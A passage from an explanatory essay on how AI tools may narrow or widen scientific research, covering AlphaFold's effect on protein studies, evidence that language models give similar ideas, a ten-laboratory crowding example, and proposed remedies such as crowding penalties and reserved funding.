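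By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited. This can be true even if research narrows. If ten teams each apply a different new AI method to the same collection of medical scans, every paper may be novel, but together they cover only one subject.

AI can also spread research across more topics. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose afterwards by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Because the structures became available almost all at once, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparing scientists who chose to use AI with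 those who didn't. Early-stage drug development had not yet shifted towards the proteins that previously lacked a known structure.

The result also fits Hao and colleagues' explanation. If AI research concentrates on subjects with plentiful data, supplying data on neglected subjects should draw some of it to them. The AI's capability may also matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar work easier and so encourages small advances, while very capable AI leads scientists to explore.

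### How alike are different models' ideas?

Language models could narrow research more directly by suggesting the same ideas to everyone. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven language models from different companies. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a hammer. The models' answers were individually about as original as the people's, but much more like one another:

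| Who answered | Average distance between answers |
|---|---|
| People | 0.738 |
| Models with ordinary instructions | 0.459 |
| Models told to be imaginative | 0.503 |
| Models told to be bold and promised $200 for the top score | 0.576 |

A distance of 0 means that the program measured no difference in meaning between the answers. The boldest instructions closed about 42% of the gap between models and people. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people), so part of it came from the form of the answers.

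In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Answers to the same question always have something in common, so a similarity of 71% to 82% is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. The critics also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models and found more than two groups of answers on each of 12 topics. These are good objections to the claim that models have only a couple of ideas. They don't affect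 the result of Wenger and Kenett, who compared models with people on the same questions.

Newer models may be even more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the requests from real users. Longer answers could explain some of this. Wenger and Kenett found that wordier answers looked more alike, and Patel and colleagues haven't yet checked the effect of length.

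Bao and colleagues' study of scientific hypotheses is more relevant to research ideas than evidence about uses for a fork. They compared the wording of hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science that 26 AI systems had written for the same papers. Models that answer immediately produced a narrow cluster of ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. The data did not clearly show whether reasoning models were more or less varied than people.

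The 6,749 scientists in the study judged the quality of the hypotheses, so their ratings don't show how similar the hypotheses were. Bao and colleagues also found that every model, including the reasoning models, was less likely than people to propose that something has no effect, and people rarely propose it themselves. Laboratories that relied on these models might therefore neglect questions like the one RECOVERY answered about hydroxychloroquine.

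### What happens when laboratories share a model

An invented example shows how similar advice leads to crowding. Ten laboratories each choose one of ten equally valuable problems, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it.

| How the laboratories choose | Average number of problems attempted | Average number solved |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the same recommendation | 1 | 0.97 |
| Five follow it and five choose at random | 4.7 | 2.1 |
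| All choose at random | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| They agree to take one problem each | 10 | 3.0 |

The recommendation is good advice for any one laboratory, because all the problems are equally valuable, but it becomes bad advice when all ten laboratories receive it. A laboratory would also underestimate λ, the rate at which others will finish, if it relied on published papers, because those papers appeared before the other nine laboratories received the same recommendation.

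Sharing a model can also make it harder for laboratories to catch one another's mistakes. If n studies are equally precise and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ (rho), the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ² is the variance of a single study's error. With a correlation of 0.2, the result can never fall below 0.2σ², which is what five fully independent studies would achieve. A thousand laboratories that used the same model to design their experiments could therefore provide no more certainty than five that worked separately.

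Bao and colleagues simulated the same problem. In their simulation, AI lets a field run more studies but also makes the studies' errors more alike and suppresses findings of no effect. A mixture of human and AI research did better than full automation, and the best share of AI was lower in mature fields, which already had plenty of studies. These results follow from the assumptions about shared errors, so they show only what could happen.

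### When concentration helps

Each of the ten laboratories could solve a problem alone, but if a problem needed eight of them, spreading out would solve nothing. Finding the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted decades earlier, and sequencing the human genome both took many people working towards a known goal.

Work concentrated on popular topics can also produce tools that later let researchers study a wider range of topics. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that crystallographers had spent decades adding to a shared archive, often while competing to solve the structures of the same popular proteins. Its predictions then made neglected proteins easier to study.

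Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work may help scientists repeat and extend one another's results, and so reach practical solutions sooner. But this requires them to notice the overlap, because two teams that don't know about each other can duplicate an experiment without anyone comparing the results. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

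### Ways to keep research varied

The evidence that using several companies' models counters this narrowing is weak. In Wenger and Kenett's tests, the average distance between answers was 0.445 for models from different companies and 0.441 for models from Meta's Llama family, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bao and colleagues likewise found no sign that models from the same company produced more similar research ideas than models from different companies. Choosing reasoning models seems to help more than mixing companies.

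*IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts designed to break fixed habits of thought can make individual ideas more novel, but that the models' solutions still lean heavily towards digital technology. Showing a model its earlier suggestions may work better. Claude's ideas were far more varied when Artiles and colleagues let it see what it had already chosen. A service that advised many laboratories could likewise show its model the suggestions it had given to other laboratories, although some would object to having their plans revealed.

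Assigning Anthropic's nine research agents different starting points improved their results as well as the variety of their work. This was one project with a single automatic score, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

A crowding penalty would lower a project's score as more laboratories join it. In the example of ten laboratories, the first to choose a problem adds 30 percentage points to the chance of solving it. The second adds only 21, because it makes a difference only if the first fails, and the third adds 14.7. A model that scored problems this way, and had data on who was working on what, would recommend a different problem to each laboratory. None of the studies of AI and narrowing described here tested such a penalty on real laboratories. The penalty's main weakness is that it needs up-to-date information about unpublished work. It would also need exceptions for problems that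 require many teams.

Funders could also reserve some money for projects that the forecast doesn't favour. If one in five of the forecaster's followers chose between A and B at random, A's share would fall only from 77.5% to 72.5%. More importantly, funders would learn more about B, provided that they judged the results by something other than citations. Otherwise B's lower popularity would count against it again. The evidence for this remedy is also indirect, and the best share to reserve is unknown.

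The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* suggests reversing predictive models to point scientists to findings the models did not predict. Backtests of crowd-avoiding models so far give this proposal only modest support.

Supplying missing data is the approach best supported by evidence from actual research, because AlphaFold's predictions were followed by a measurable shift towards less-studied proteins. This may be hard to repeat in fields without a large archive for an AI system to learn from, where someone would first have to pay for measurements on subjects that few people currently study.
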